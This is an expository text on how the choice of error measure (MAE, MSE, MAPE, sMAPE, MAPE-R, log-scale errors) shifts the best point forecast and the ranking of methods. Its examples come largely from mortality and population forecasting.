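Forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the MAE by about 3%, and forecasting the median instead of the mean raises the MSE by about 5%. These differences are small but large enough to reverse the ranking of two good models. The median forecast is too low by 0.133 on average, so it looks biased when judged by the mean error. The mean forecast has no such bias, but it is too high 60% of the time.

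In the Lee-Carter model, for example, if the shocks to the index k are normally distributed, each future log death rate has a symmetric distribution and the death rate itself has a lognormal one. Converting the central forecast of the log rate back to a rate gives the median rate, which is too low if death rates are scored by the MSE, because the MSE favours the mean. The mean is only 0.5% higher than the median if the standard deviation of the log rate is 0.1, but 13% higher if it is 0.5, as in the table. Scoring by the MAE avoids this problem, because the median of the log rate is the log of the median rate.

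Minimizing the MAE can produce forecasts that are too low when counts are small. The median gives the lowest expected MAE, and Stephan Kolassa points out in a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, that the median may be zero even when the mean is not. Suppose a forecaster expects an average of 0.6 deaths at each of ten ages in a small population, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of no deaths at a given age is 55%, so forecasting zero at every age gives the lowest expected MAE, even though the forecaster expects six deaths in total.

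The means of separate groups add up to the mean of their total, but medians usually don't add up in this way. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through two independent skewed quantities, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. Their total has a mean of 4, but its median is 3.672, which is more than the 3.356 obtained by adding the two medians. The paper concludes that squared error is the right measure for forecasts that have to add up to a total, unless the distributions are symmetric. Forecasts of deaths by age and of total deaths are one example.

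### Telling forecasters the target in advance

Gneiting uses a simulation to show how badly a comparison can go wrong when the measure doesn't suit the forecasts. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean for each day. The optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05.

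| | MSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist has the lowest MAE despite ignoring all the data. The values are so skewed that each day's median is less than half its mean, so the statistician, who forecasts the mean, is too high on most days. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, the MAE falls to 0.86, which is lower than the pessimist's.

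Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for forecasts should tell the forecaster in advance either the error measure or the quantity they want, such as the mean. If they disclose the measure, the forecaster can work out the best number to give. If they name the quantity, they should score the forecasts with a measure that is consistent for it, meaning that forecasting this quantity minimises the expected score. Kolassa (2020), *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, makes the same case in a commentary on M4, a competition between forecasting methods on 100,000 series. In *Forecasting*, Kolassa adds that it usually makes no sense to judge one set of point forecasts by several measures.

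*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) instead cites Kolassa as the reason for reporting four measures, because the ranking depends on which one is used. This is reasonable as long as nobody expects the same forecasts to rank first on all four. Gneiting also accepts multiple measures, provided they are all consistent for the same target.

Some forecasters already choose between the mean and the median according to the error measure. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected epidemic forecasts from many teams. Its scoring note, *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), uses absolute error for point forecasts and tells teams to submit medians. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (2020) takes two forecasts from most of its models, the mean for scoring by RMSE and the median for scoring by MAE.

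Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, describe machine-learning papers that compare methods by MAE after training only their own method to minimise absolute errors. The competing methods are trained on squared errors, so they predict the mean, which puts them at a disadvantage when judged by MAE.

Gneiting also describes how the US Census Bureau planned to check its population estimates against the 2010 census using five measures, including the RMSE and the MAPE. The mean minimises the RMSE, but a number below both the mean and the median minimises the MAPE, so Gneiting calls minimising both "an impossible task".

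### Objections to the rule

Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, accepts the first half of Gneiting's advice but argues that naming the target isn't enough. Squared error is only one of infinitely many measures that are consistent for the mean. They all have the form

S(f, y) = φ(y) − φ(f) − φ′(f)(y − f)

where y is the actual value, f is the forecast, φ is a function that curves upwards, and φ′ is its slope. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives the squared error. Choosing φ(y) = −ln y gives y/f − ln(y/f) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast.

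Patton proves that these measures all rank two forecasters in the same order under three conditions: one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use correct models, and neither model contains estimation error. If any condition fails, the order can depend on the measure, even though both forecasters are predicting the mean. The MSE and MAE can then rank the forecasters differently even when outcomes are symmetric.

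In Patton's main example, US inflation, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts beat those from a survey of professional forecasters by squared error, and both beat those from a survey of consumers. This order changes under other measures that are also consistent for the mean but penalise errors in one direction more heavily. Patton therefore advises telling forecasters exactly which measure will be used to evaluate their forecasts. This advice is especially relevant to mortality forecasting, because the Lee-Carter model is only an approximation.

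When the choice of measure is hard to justify, researchers can check whether it affects how forecasters rank. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) proposes the Murphy diagram, which plots each forecaster's average score over a family of simple measures from which every measure consistent for the target can be built. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well on all the consistent measures, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on which one is used.

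*Forecasting and loss functions*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting competition, raises a more practical objection. A single forecast may have many uses, so no one measure can match them all, and there was little evidence that fitting a model with the same measure used to judge it would change the comparisons. Gneiting would answer the first point by publishing a full probability distribution, from which each user can take the mean, the median or anything else, but the second point can only be settled with data.

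### How often the choice changes the result

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of error measure affects the ranking of forecasting methods. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021) compares common measures in a large empirical study and finds that the methods' average ranks differ only slightly from one measure to another. *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, a commentary on the M4 competition, says that the results of earlier competitions always depended on the measure.

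A recent benchmark, *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that both are partly right. It tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications run by the payment company Alipay, in 18 settings that varied the length of history, the horizon and whether related series were forecast together. The model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in 54.4% of the 23,220 combinations of series and setting.

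The rankings were more alike when averaged over all the contests, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). Xue and colleagues ranked the models in each contest and averaged the ranks, and the table shows each model's resulting place.

| Model | Type | Place by MAE | Place by MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained on Alipay data | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained on other data | 2 | 5 |
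| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained on other data | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained on Alipay data | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Pretrained on other data | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained on Alipay data | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained on Alipay data | 7 | 4 |
| DLinear | Trained on Alipay data | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Simple baseline | 9 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | Simple baseline | 10 | 10 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the measure, which is true of the top model and the bottom three. But all three pretrained models rank lower by MSE than by MAE, and the three models that overtake them were all trained on Alipay data. The choice of measure could therefore affect a decision about whether to use a pretrained model.

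Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to the MSE's sensitivity to large errors. Another contributor could be that many pretrained models forecast a set of quantiles and give the median as their point forecast, which suits the MAE better than the MSE. The rank correlation between the measures also varied with the kind of series, from 0.44 to 0.98 across eight groups, and the two lowest values were for groups of hard-to-predict series.

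Averaging ranks also limits the effect of a huge error, which can lower a model by at most nine places. The models' MSEs ran from 565 to 1,208 in one group, made up of series with a strong trend but little seasonality or regularity, and stayed below 15 in the other seven groups. If the MSEs themselves were averaged, with the eight groups counted equally, this group would supply 97% of CrossFormer's average, and TimesFM-2.5 would move from sixth place to first. By MAE, the same group was only 3.6 times as hard as the easiest one.

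Xue and colleagues take CrossFormer's consistently good MSE ranks to mean that it has fewer catastrophic failures, and recommend it to people who worry about the worst case. The ranks don't support this, because they don't reflect how large a failure is. In the difficult group, CrossFormer had an average MSE rank of 2.3, against 5.1 for TimesFM-2.5, but its average MSE was higher, at 587 against 565. Like model B, it was usually closer to the actual values, but occasional large errors raised its average MSE.

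## Percentage errors: MPE, MAPE and the symmetric MAPE

Percentage errors are popular because they have no units and most people understand "off by 5%" at once. In the 2007 survey figures that Gneiting cites, 44% of business respondents used absolute percentage errors, more than used absolute or squared errors. Academics used percentage errors less. Among forecasting papers from 2008, Gneiting found them in 8 of 32 in the *International Journal of Forecasting* and 2 of 63 in *Monthly Weather Review*.

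Percentage errors only make sense for quantities with a meaningful zero, which gives meteorologists a good reason to avoid them. If the forecast is 12°C and the actual temperature is 10°C, the error is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 53.6 and 50, and the error is 7%. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize machine-learning papers that apply the MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, where it is clearly unsuitable.

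Populations, deaths and death rates do have a meaningful zero, and demographers rely heavily on percentage errors. They often call the MPE the mean algebraic percentage error, or MALPE. *Navigating Demographic Uncertainty* (2025), a study of population projections for Swedish municipalities, still uses the MALPE and the MAPE.

### Actual values at or near zero

At an age where nobody died, any forecast above zero has an infinite percentage error, and a forecast of zero gives 0/0, which is undefined. One such error makes the average infinite or undefined too. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows this problem in ordinary data, including monthly sales of a lubricant and monthly returns on Disney shares.

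Small values distort percentage errors nearly as much. Suppose a small country has 20,000 ten-year-olds with a true death rate of 0.0001, and a forecaster who knows this rate forecasts two deaths a year. The actual number varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution.

| Actual deaths | Chance | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | Infinite |
| 1 | 27% | −100% |
| 2 | 27% | 0% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% |
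| 4 | 9% | 50% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 60% or more |

The MAPE of this forecast is 47%, even without the years in which nobody died. At an age with 1,000 expected deaths, an equally good forecast has a MAPE of about 2.5%. In an average over ages, the ten-year-olds would contribute 19 times as much, purely because of chance. A rare cause of death has the same effect at any age.

Researchers sometimes drop the zeros, but this removes cases in which the forecast was too high. Others replace them with a small number, but the result then depends on the number they choose. For the forecast above, counting no deaths as half a death gives an absolute percentage error of 300%, and counting it as a tenth of a death gives 1,900%. Hewamalage and colleagues describe another method, which takes the arctangent of each absolute percentage error. This barely changes small errors and turns an infinite one into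 1.57, but the result no longer has the simple meaning of a percentage.

### Why the MPE and the mean error can disagree

In the two-value example near the start, the ME was positive and the MPE negative because the MPE divides each error by the actual value. The error of 5 on the actual value of 10 counted as 50%, while the error of 10 on the actual value of 100 counted as only 10%.

The weights differ far more with death rates. If the rate is 0.0001 at age 10 and 0.1 at age 85, an error of a given size counts a thousand times as much at age 10 as at age 85. The sign of the MPE can then depend almost entirely on a few ages at which hardly anyone dies.

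The MPE can also mislead when there is only one quantity to forecast. For an uncertain outcome Y and a forecast f, the expected percentage error, as a fraction, is

E[(Y − f)/Y] = 1 − f × E[1/Y]

The expected MPE is zero when f = 1/E[1/Y], which is the harmonic mean of Y. The harmonic mean is below the ordinary mean whenever Y varies, so a forecast of the ordinary mean has a negative expected MPE. In the lognormal example from the last section, with a median of 1 and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the mean and E[1/Y] are both 1.133. A forecast of the mean is unbiased, but its expected MPE is 1 − 1.133², or −28%.

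### True and false claims about asymmetry

Many writers on forecasting have called the MAPE asymmetric, but they have not always meant the same thing. Hyndman's blog post *Errors on percentage errors* traces the idea to Scott Armstrong, who wrote in 1985 that the measure favours estimates below the actual values. Armstrong and Collopy's 1992 paper, *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, argued that it penalises forecasts above the actual value more heavily than forecasts below it. Spyros Makridakis gave an example the following year. If the forecast is 150 and the actual value is 100, the error is 50%, but if the forecast is 100 and the actual value is 150, the error is 33%.

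In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Anne Koehler mistakenly wrote that the heavier penalty was on positive errors. Hyndman corrects this in his post, saying that it is on negative errors. He suspects that they had been thinking of a forecast that is too high as a positive error. Hyndman (2025) retold the history under the same title, forty years after Armstrong's remark.

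Makridakis's example is correct, because swapping the forecast and the actual value changes the denominator. Percentage errors are also limited in only one direction, since a non-negative forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low, while a forecast ten times the actual value is 900% too high. As Hewamalage and colleagues point out, forecasting zero every time therefore gives a MAPE of exactly 100%, which is better than that of any model with a MAPE above 100%.

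For a given actual value, forecasts that are too high or too low by the same amount have the same absolute percentage error. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an error of 10%, as Goodwin and Lawton pointed out in 1999. The percentage errors in Makridakis's example differ only because the actual values do.

Hyndman doesn't find these arguments particularly useful, since whether symmetry matters depends on the problem. That is reasonable for a single error with a known actual value. But a forecaster has to choose a number before knowing the actual value, and the changing denominator then favors low forecasts.

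### The forecast that minimises the MAPE

The argument used earlier for the MAE needs only one change. Imagine raising the forecast f by a tiny amount δ. If the outcome y is above f, the percentage error shrinks by δ/y, and if y is below f, it grows by δ/y. Writing p(y) for the probability of each outcome, the expected absolute percentage error changes by

δ × [Σ p(y)/y over outcomes below f − Σ p(y)/y over outcomes above f]

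The best forecast is the point at which the two sums balance. It is the median of Y after multiplying the probability of each outcome by 1/y, which gives low outcomes extra weight. (For a continuous distribution, integrals replace the sums.)

Suppose the outcomes 50, 100 and 200 are equally likely. The extra weights are in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so the lowest outcome has more than half of the total weight and the best forecast is 50. The MAPE of that forecast is 42%, compared with 50% for a forecast of 100, the ordinary median. In the example of the ten-year-olds, forecasting one death instead of two lowers the MAPE from 47% to 42%, although the forecaster knows the true average is two.

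For a lognormal outcome there is a simple formula. Let x = ln y have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Multiplying its density by 1/y, which is e^(−x), changes the exponent to

−(x − m)²/(2σ²) − x = −(x − (m − σ²))²/(2σ²) + constant

This is again a normal distribution with the same spread, but its centre is lower by σ². The best forecast is therefore exp(m − σ²). With m = 0 and σ = 0.5, it is exp(−0.25), or 0.779. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, notes that this is also the mode of the distribution, its most likely value.

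The table compares four forecasts of this outcome.

| Forecast | Mean error | MPE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.133 (the mean) | 0 | −28% | 0.447 | 50% |
| 1 (the median) | 0.133 | −13% | 0.434 | 43% |
| 0.882 (the harmonic mean) | 0.251 | 0% | 0.445 | 39% |
| 0.779 (lowest MAPE) | 0.354 | 12% | 0.475 | 38% |

The last forecast is 31% below the mean and is too low 69% of the time. A forecaster who switches from the mean to this forecast reduces the MAPE by about a quarter without knowing anything more about the outcome.

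*Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) notes that the best forecast by the MAPE is never above the median and is sometimes far below it. The paper uses a version of the MAPE that handles actual values of zero by setting the error to f/(1 + f), where f is the forecast. This lowers the best forecast further, often to zero if most outcomes are small. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) moves all the values further from zero and finds that the best forecast by the MAPE then approaches the median.

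Anyone who wants the lowest MAPE can fit a model to minimise it. *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) shows that this is the same as minimising absolute errors, with each error weighted by one over the actual value.

In an extreme example, Gneiting simulates a volatile asset whose value sometimes comes extremely close to zero. As a result, the statistician, who forecasts the true mean each day, has a MAPE of about 26 million per cent. The pessimist, who always forecasts 0.05, has a MAPE of 1.4 million per cent, and a constant forecast of 0.0000000001 has a MAPE of 100%. No forecast minimises the MAPE for this asset, because for any positive forecast, a smaller one has a lower MAPE.

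Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual value reverses the incentive. The optimist, who always forecasts 5, then beats the statistician and the pessimist. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* found both effects among methods of combining stock price forecasts. Methods that always give lower figures than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, while those that always give higher figures ranked better when the forecast was in the denominator.

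A researcher who chooses between models by the MAPE of their death rates therefore risks choosing one whose rates are too low. That model would then tend to overestimate life expectancy.

### The symmetric MAPE

The symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

sMAPE = (100/n) Σ 2|yᵢ − fᵢ| / (|yᵢ| + |fᵢ|)

In Makridakis's example the error is now 40% in both directions, and no error can exceed 200%.

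Several formulas are called the symmetric MAPE. Armstrong's 1985 version has no absolute value bars in the denominator, and Makridakis's 1993 version has them around the sum of the actual and forecast values. The formulas agree as long as neither the data nor the forecasts are negative. Otherwise Armstrong's version can be negative and Makridakis's has no upper limit. The M3 forecasting competition (2000) used Armstrong's version and included some negative forecasts. Hyndman could not reproduce its published results with any of the formulas.

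The sMAPE stays the same if you swap the forecast and the actual value, but for a given actual value it is larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the sMAPE may therefore favour models that forecast slightly too high.

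Whether the sMAPE removes the MAPE's pull towards low forecasts depends on the distribution of outcomes. For positive values, the sMAPE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual value, so a forecast of double the actual value gives the same error as a forecast of half of it. For a lognormal outcome, the forecast that minimises the expected sMAPE is therefore the median, and the pull disappears. If outcomes are symmetric around their mean, as in a normal distribution well above zero, the best forecast is slightly above the median.

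Zeros remain a serious problem. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, subtitled "Unnecessary or Dangerous", points out that when the actual value is zero, the error is 200% for any nonzero forecast. A forecast of 0.1 deaths then scores no better than a forecast of 1,000. A forecast of exactly zero gives 0/0, which some researchers count as a perfect score.

A modified version, which Hewamalage and colleagues trace to a 2017 proposal, keeps the denominator from becoming too small. It replaces |y| + |f| with |y| + |f| + 0.1, or with 0.6 if that is larger. These constants are not adjusted to the scale of the data. At most ages, a death rate and its forecast add up to less than 0.5, so the measure would divide every error by 0.6 and become a constant multiple of the MAE. In 2025, the journal *Foresight* ran a special feature on the sMAPE, which included a modified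 version by Slawek Smyl. In reply, Kolassa called for using simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in a range of situations.

In *Zero-Shot Forecasting Mortality Rates*, Petnehazi, Gall and colleagues (2025) used the sMAPE to compare 13 methods on 50 sets of national data, with 111 ages in each. One was ARIMA, a standard method that forecasts each series from its own past. For forecasts five years ahead, ARIMA had a lower median sMAPE than Lee-Carter (11.4% against 14.1%) but a higher mean sMAPE (30.8% against 19.8%).

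ARIMA was comparable with other methods at older ages but had very large errors at young ages, where rates are tiny. The researchers raised any forecast below 0.000001 to that value. If the actual rate is 0.0001, a forecast at this minimum has an sMAPE of 196%. A few such forecasts raise the mean a great deal but hardly affect the median, so which method looks better depends on whether the mean or the median is used.

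### A test on simulated series

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, applied several error measures to the same forecasts. They compared TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods on 7,200 series simulated from nine known processes. Each method forecast 12 values from the preceding 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations. Their main measure was the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides the errors by the average error of a simple forecast on the earlier data.

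One process simulates intermittent demand, such as sales of a spare part that nobody buys in 70% of periods. The MAPE was undefined for all 800 of its series because each contained a zero. The comparison therefore excluded the process on which the other measures disagreed most.

The sMAPE could be calculated for these series, but the results were not useful. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE of the six methods at every length but also the highest sMAPE, between 192% and 199%. Its forecasts were usually close to zero but not exactly zero, so the error was 200% whenever there was no demand. The naive method, which here repeats the last value, had an sMAPE of 84% to 87% because the last value was often exactly zero. Forecasting zero every time would give an sMAPE of about 60%, because the error would be 200% in the 30% of periods with demand and zero in the rest.

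The MAPE also appeared to change the ranking on a process with a yearly cycle that drifts over time. The seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, ranked first on the MAPE. On the MASE, AutoARIMA, which selects an ARIMA model automatically, ranked first at every length from 48 observations upwards. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to the MAPE's asymmetry.

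Their own figures suggest another explanation. They report the MAPE as one average over all four lengths but the MASE separately for each length. The last column below averages the MASE over all four lengths too.

| | MAPE, all lengths | MASE, 24 | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | MASE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
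| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

The two measures rank these methods in the same order when averaged over series lengths. AutoARIMA's place in that average is determined by its poor result on the shortest series, where two yearly cycles were too few for it to fit any seasonal model. Asymmetry could have had little effect on the ranking, because the series have a level of about 100 and the errors are only 2% or 3%, so the denominator barely varies.

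The leading method differs between the MASE and the MAPE for only one of the other processes with a defined MAPE. For that process, a combination of three classical methods has the lowest MASE and TimesFM-3 has the lowest MAPE, but the leading methods are within about 2% of each other on both measures.

### The debate in population forecasting

Demographers have mostly argued about how large errors affect the MAPE. An absolute percentage error cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few badly forecast places can raise the average well above the typical error. Tayman and Swanson (1999), in *On the validity of MAPE as a measure of population forecast accuracy*, call the MAPE the most common summary of accuracy in their field and argue against relying on it alone. *In search of the ideal measure of accuracy for subnational demographic forecasts* (Tayman and colleagues, 1999) looks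 for a transformation that would stop large errors from inflating the average while using most of the information in the errors.

The result was the rescaled MAPE, or MAPE-R. If xᵢ is the absolute percentage error for place i, it can be written as

MAPE-R = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^λ]^(1/λ)

The forecaster uses the Box-Cox transformation to choose the power λ that makes the transformed errors as symmetric as possible. With λ = 1, the result is the ordinary MAPE. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric mean of the errors.

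If the errors are 1%, 4% and 25% and λ is 0.5, the square roots are 1, 2 and 5. Their average is 2.67, and squaring this gives a MAPE-R of 7.1%, compared with an ordinary MAPE of 10%. For forecasts of the population of 2,481 US counties in 2000, made with data up to 1990, the MAPE was 6.2% and the MAPE-R was 4.4%, which is close to the median error.

A weakness of MAPE-R is that it depends on the choice of λ. With λ = 0.25, the same three errors give a MAPE-R of 5.8%. If a researcher estimates λ separately for two methods, part of the difference between their scores can come from λ rather than accuracy. *On MAPE-R as a measure of cross-sectional estimation and forecast accuracy* simplifies the calculation but notes that the Box-Cox step can be unstable, and it considers a geometric average as an alternative.

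Rayer (2007), in *Population forecast accuracy*, examined whether the choice of error measure matters in practice. The study compared the MAPE with the median error and another outlier-resistant measure, using many simple extrapolation methods and a century of data on US counties. The MAPE was higher than the other two. But apart from rare cases with extreme outliers, Rayer found "not a single instance" in which another measure would have fundamentally changed the evaluation. Where the measures differed, it was not always clear that the alternatives were more accurate.

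The two sides are partly answering different questions. A county official who wants to know how wrong a forecast usually is is better served by the median error or the MAPE-R. Someone choosing a method may want large errors to count in full, because a town that plans for twice as many schoolchildren as it gets has a real problem. Rayer's result is reassuring for this second use, but only for total populations, which are rarely near zero. The mortality study by Petnehazi and colleagues shows that a few large percentage errors can change the ranking when actual values are tiny.

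### When the MAPE is safe

The MAPE works well for positive quantities that are far from zero and uncertain by only a small percentage. Life expectancy, for example, is around 80 years in rich countries and forecasts are usually within a few per cent, so the denominator hardly changes and the MAPE ranks models almost exactly as the MAE does. The MAPE usually also works well for the total population of a country or a large county.

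If a death rate is lognormally distributed, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median multiplied by exp(−σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the log rate. This forecast is 1% below the median if σ is 0.1, 4% below if it is 0.2 and 22% below if it is 0.5. Chance variation in the number of deaths alone makes σ roughly one over the square root of the expected number, so σ is about 0.1 at an age with 100 expected deaths and about 0.2 at an age with 25. Uncertainty about the future trend adds to σ. Combining single years of age into wider groups reduces the part due to chance.

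Even then, the MAPE suits only a user who wants a 10% error to count equally at every age or in every place, however few people it affects. Dividing the total absolute error by the total of the actual values gives a percentage in which larger groups count for more. A user can check whether the MAPE favours low forecasts by reducing every forecast by 5% and recalculating it. If the MAPE falls even though the mean error showed no sign that the original forecasts were too high, a low MAPE is partly a result of forecasting low.

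## Death rates or their logarithms: how the scale decides which ages count

A forecaster who fits a model to log death rates can measure the forecast errors in logs or convert the forecasts back to death rates first. This choice determines which ages dominate the result, because death rates vary so much with age. Compared with the rate at age 5, the death rate among Spanish men in 2020 was about 36 times as high at age 50 and 2,429 times as high at age 90. Santolino (2023) gives these figures in *Should Selection of the Optimum Stochastic Mortality Model Be Based on ...*, a *Risks* article on whether to judge models by errors in death rates or in their logarithms.

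Suppose a forecast of death rates is 10% too high at both age 5 and age 90. The absolute error in the death rate is 2,429 times as large at age 90, and the squared error is 5.9 million times as large. An average of squared errors in rates therefore depends almost entirely on the oldest ages. On the log scale, both errors are 0.095 in size, so the two ages count equally.

### Log errors as relative errors

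For an actual value y and a forecast f, the size of the log error is |ln(f/y)|. When f is close to y, ln(f/y) is close to f/y − 1, so the log error is close to the absolute percentage error. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, show that it is even closer to the symmetric percentage error, which the symmetric MAPE averages. A forecast of double or half the actual value has a log error of 0.69 and a symmetric percentage error of 67%, but the absolute percentage error is 100% for double and 50% for half.

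Bosse and colleagues also show that a log error measures how badly a forecaster misjudged the rate of growth, which in mortality forecasting is the pace at which death rates fall. If a forecast starts from the right rate but its yearly decline in the log rate is too small or too large by 0.01, the log error after 20 years is 0.20 in size, whatever the age. Converted back to death rates, the forecast is 22% too high if the decline was too small but only 18% too low if it was too large, so the error in rates is larger when the forecast is too pessimistic.

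Bosse and colleagues studied forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe. Scoring them on the log scale changed the ranking of the models, whether the researchers grouped the results by date, country or type of forecast. The penalty for failing to predict the start of a wave was larger on the log scale, and the penalty for failing to predict the decline after a peak was smaller. The researchers recommend using log scores alongside ordinary ones. Errors in raw numbers are also useful, since they are largest where the most people fall ill.

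### Two forecasts that tie on one scale

Santolino illustrates the problem with two imaginary forecasts for Spanish men in 2020. Model A is 40% too high at every age below 50 and 5% too high at every age above 50. Model B is 5% too high below 50 and 40% too high above. The table gives the total errors over all ages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of log rates | 5.780 | 5.780 |
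| Squared errors of rates | 0.003 | 0.220 |
| Absolute percentage errors of rates, as fractions | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Absolute percentage errors of log rates, as fractions | 3.20 | 7.51 |

The two models tie because there are 50 ages on each side of 50, so each model has an error of 40% at 50 ages and 5% at the other 50. In logs these errors are 0.336 and 0.049, which gives each model a total squared log error of 50 × 0.336² + 50 × 0.049², or 5.78. Both have a MAPE of 22.5%.

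Measured by squared errors of rates, B's total is about 64 times A's. The ages above 50 alone would give that ratio, because B's errors there are eight times as large as A's and their squares are 64 times as large. A's errors of 40% at 50 different ages add almost nothing to the total.

An annuity provider, whose payments depend on how long people live after retirement, would be much better off with A. For a study of deaths among children and young adults, B is clearly better. A and B tie on log errors and on the MAPE, but that verdict is right only for someone who cares equally about every year of age.

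### Four versions of the Lee-Carter model

Santolino then tests four ways of fitting the Lee-Carter model. The original version minimises squared errors in the log rates, here without adjusting k to match total deaths. The lognormal version assumes normally distributed errors in the log rates and forecasts the mean death rate, which is slightly above the median given by the original version. The median version minimises absolute errors in the log rates. The Poisson version treats the number of deaths at each age as a Poisson count, so ages with many deaths have more influence on the fit.

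The data cover men aged 0 to 100 in nine countries: Belgium, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Spain, the UK, the US and either Austria or Australia (the article's text and tables disagree). Santolino fitted each version to data up to 1990, forecast the remaining years to about 2020, then added a year of data and repeated this until only one year was left to forecast. That makes about 270 tests, though they overlap heavily.

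The Poisson version was the most accurate in 80.82% of the tests when judged by squared errors of rates (84.87% in the preprint), but in only 6.64% when judged by squared errors of log rates. On log rates, the lognormal version came first most often, in 47.23% of the tests.

The average explanation ratios show the same reversal. This ratio is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of a naive forecast, which repeats each age's average rate from the fitting years. The Poisson version had the lowest explanation ratio in log rates, 83.9% against 92.4% to 93.1% for the others, but the highest in rates, 89.6% against 80% to 84%.

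Splitting the errors at age 50 explains the reversal. The table shows how often the Poisson version was the most accurate of the four.

| | Ages 0–50 | Ages 51–100 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared errors of log rates | 1.84% | 95.57% | 6.64% |
| Squared errors of rates | 2.21% | 80.81% | 80.82% |
| Absolute percentage errors of rates | 7.38% | 96.68% | 36.16% |
| Absolute percentage errors of log rates | 2.21% | 91.51% | 35.79% |

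By all four measures, the Poisson version is usually the best above age 50 and hardly ever the best below it. The measures disagree only when the two age groups are combined, because they weight the groups differently. For squared errors of rates, the result for all ages matches the result for ages 51 to 100, apart from rounding, so the errors at the 51 younger ages made practically no difference to which version came first.

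The weights are lopsided in the fitted values for the US. With the original version, ages 0 to 50 account for 62% of the total squared error in log rates but only 0.3% of that in rates.

Those fitted values would also have been a poor guide to choosing a version. Measured by squared errors in the death rates, the lognormal version fitted the past data best in seven of the nine countries but gave the best forecasts in only 8% of the tests.

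An appendix to the article compares lognormal and Poisson versions with two indices instead of one. The Poisson version is more accurate in most tests on both scales, with 53% on squared errors of log rates and 63% on squared errors of rates. Santolino considers these results in line with the main ones, but the ranking no longer reverses between scales. A model with one index can only gain accuracy at some ages by losing it at others, and a second index probably reduces this trade-off.

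Santolino recommends squared errors of log rates or percentage errors of rates for ages with low mortality, and squared errors of rates or percentage errors of log rates for ages with high mortality. However, percentage errors of log rates have a flaw that makes them unsuitable at any age.

### Percentage errors of log rates

A percentage error of a log rate divides the log error by the log of the actual rate, so it depends on the unit used for death rates. A rate of 0.001 per person equals 1 per 1,000, but the logarithm of 0.001 is −6.91 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

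The table shows the percentage errors of the log rates for a forecast that is 10% too high at two ages.

| Unit | Age with a death rate of 0.001 | Age with a death rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per person | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | Infinite | 2.1% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The error at the older age counts three times as much as the error at the younger age when rates are per person, but half as much when they are per 100,000. A researcher could therefore change which model ranks first by changing the unit. The log error itself is 0.095 in every cell, because changing the unit adds the same constant to the logs of the forecast and the actual rate.

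*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* points out that the MAPE needs data with a meaningful zero. Log rates lack one, because they are zero wherever the death rate equals one unit. For rates per person, this occurs only at extreme ages, so the percentage error gives more weight to older ages. In Santolino's example, the totals of 3.20 and 7.51 imply that an error above age 50 counted on average about 3.3 times as much as the same log error below it.

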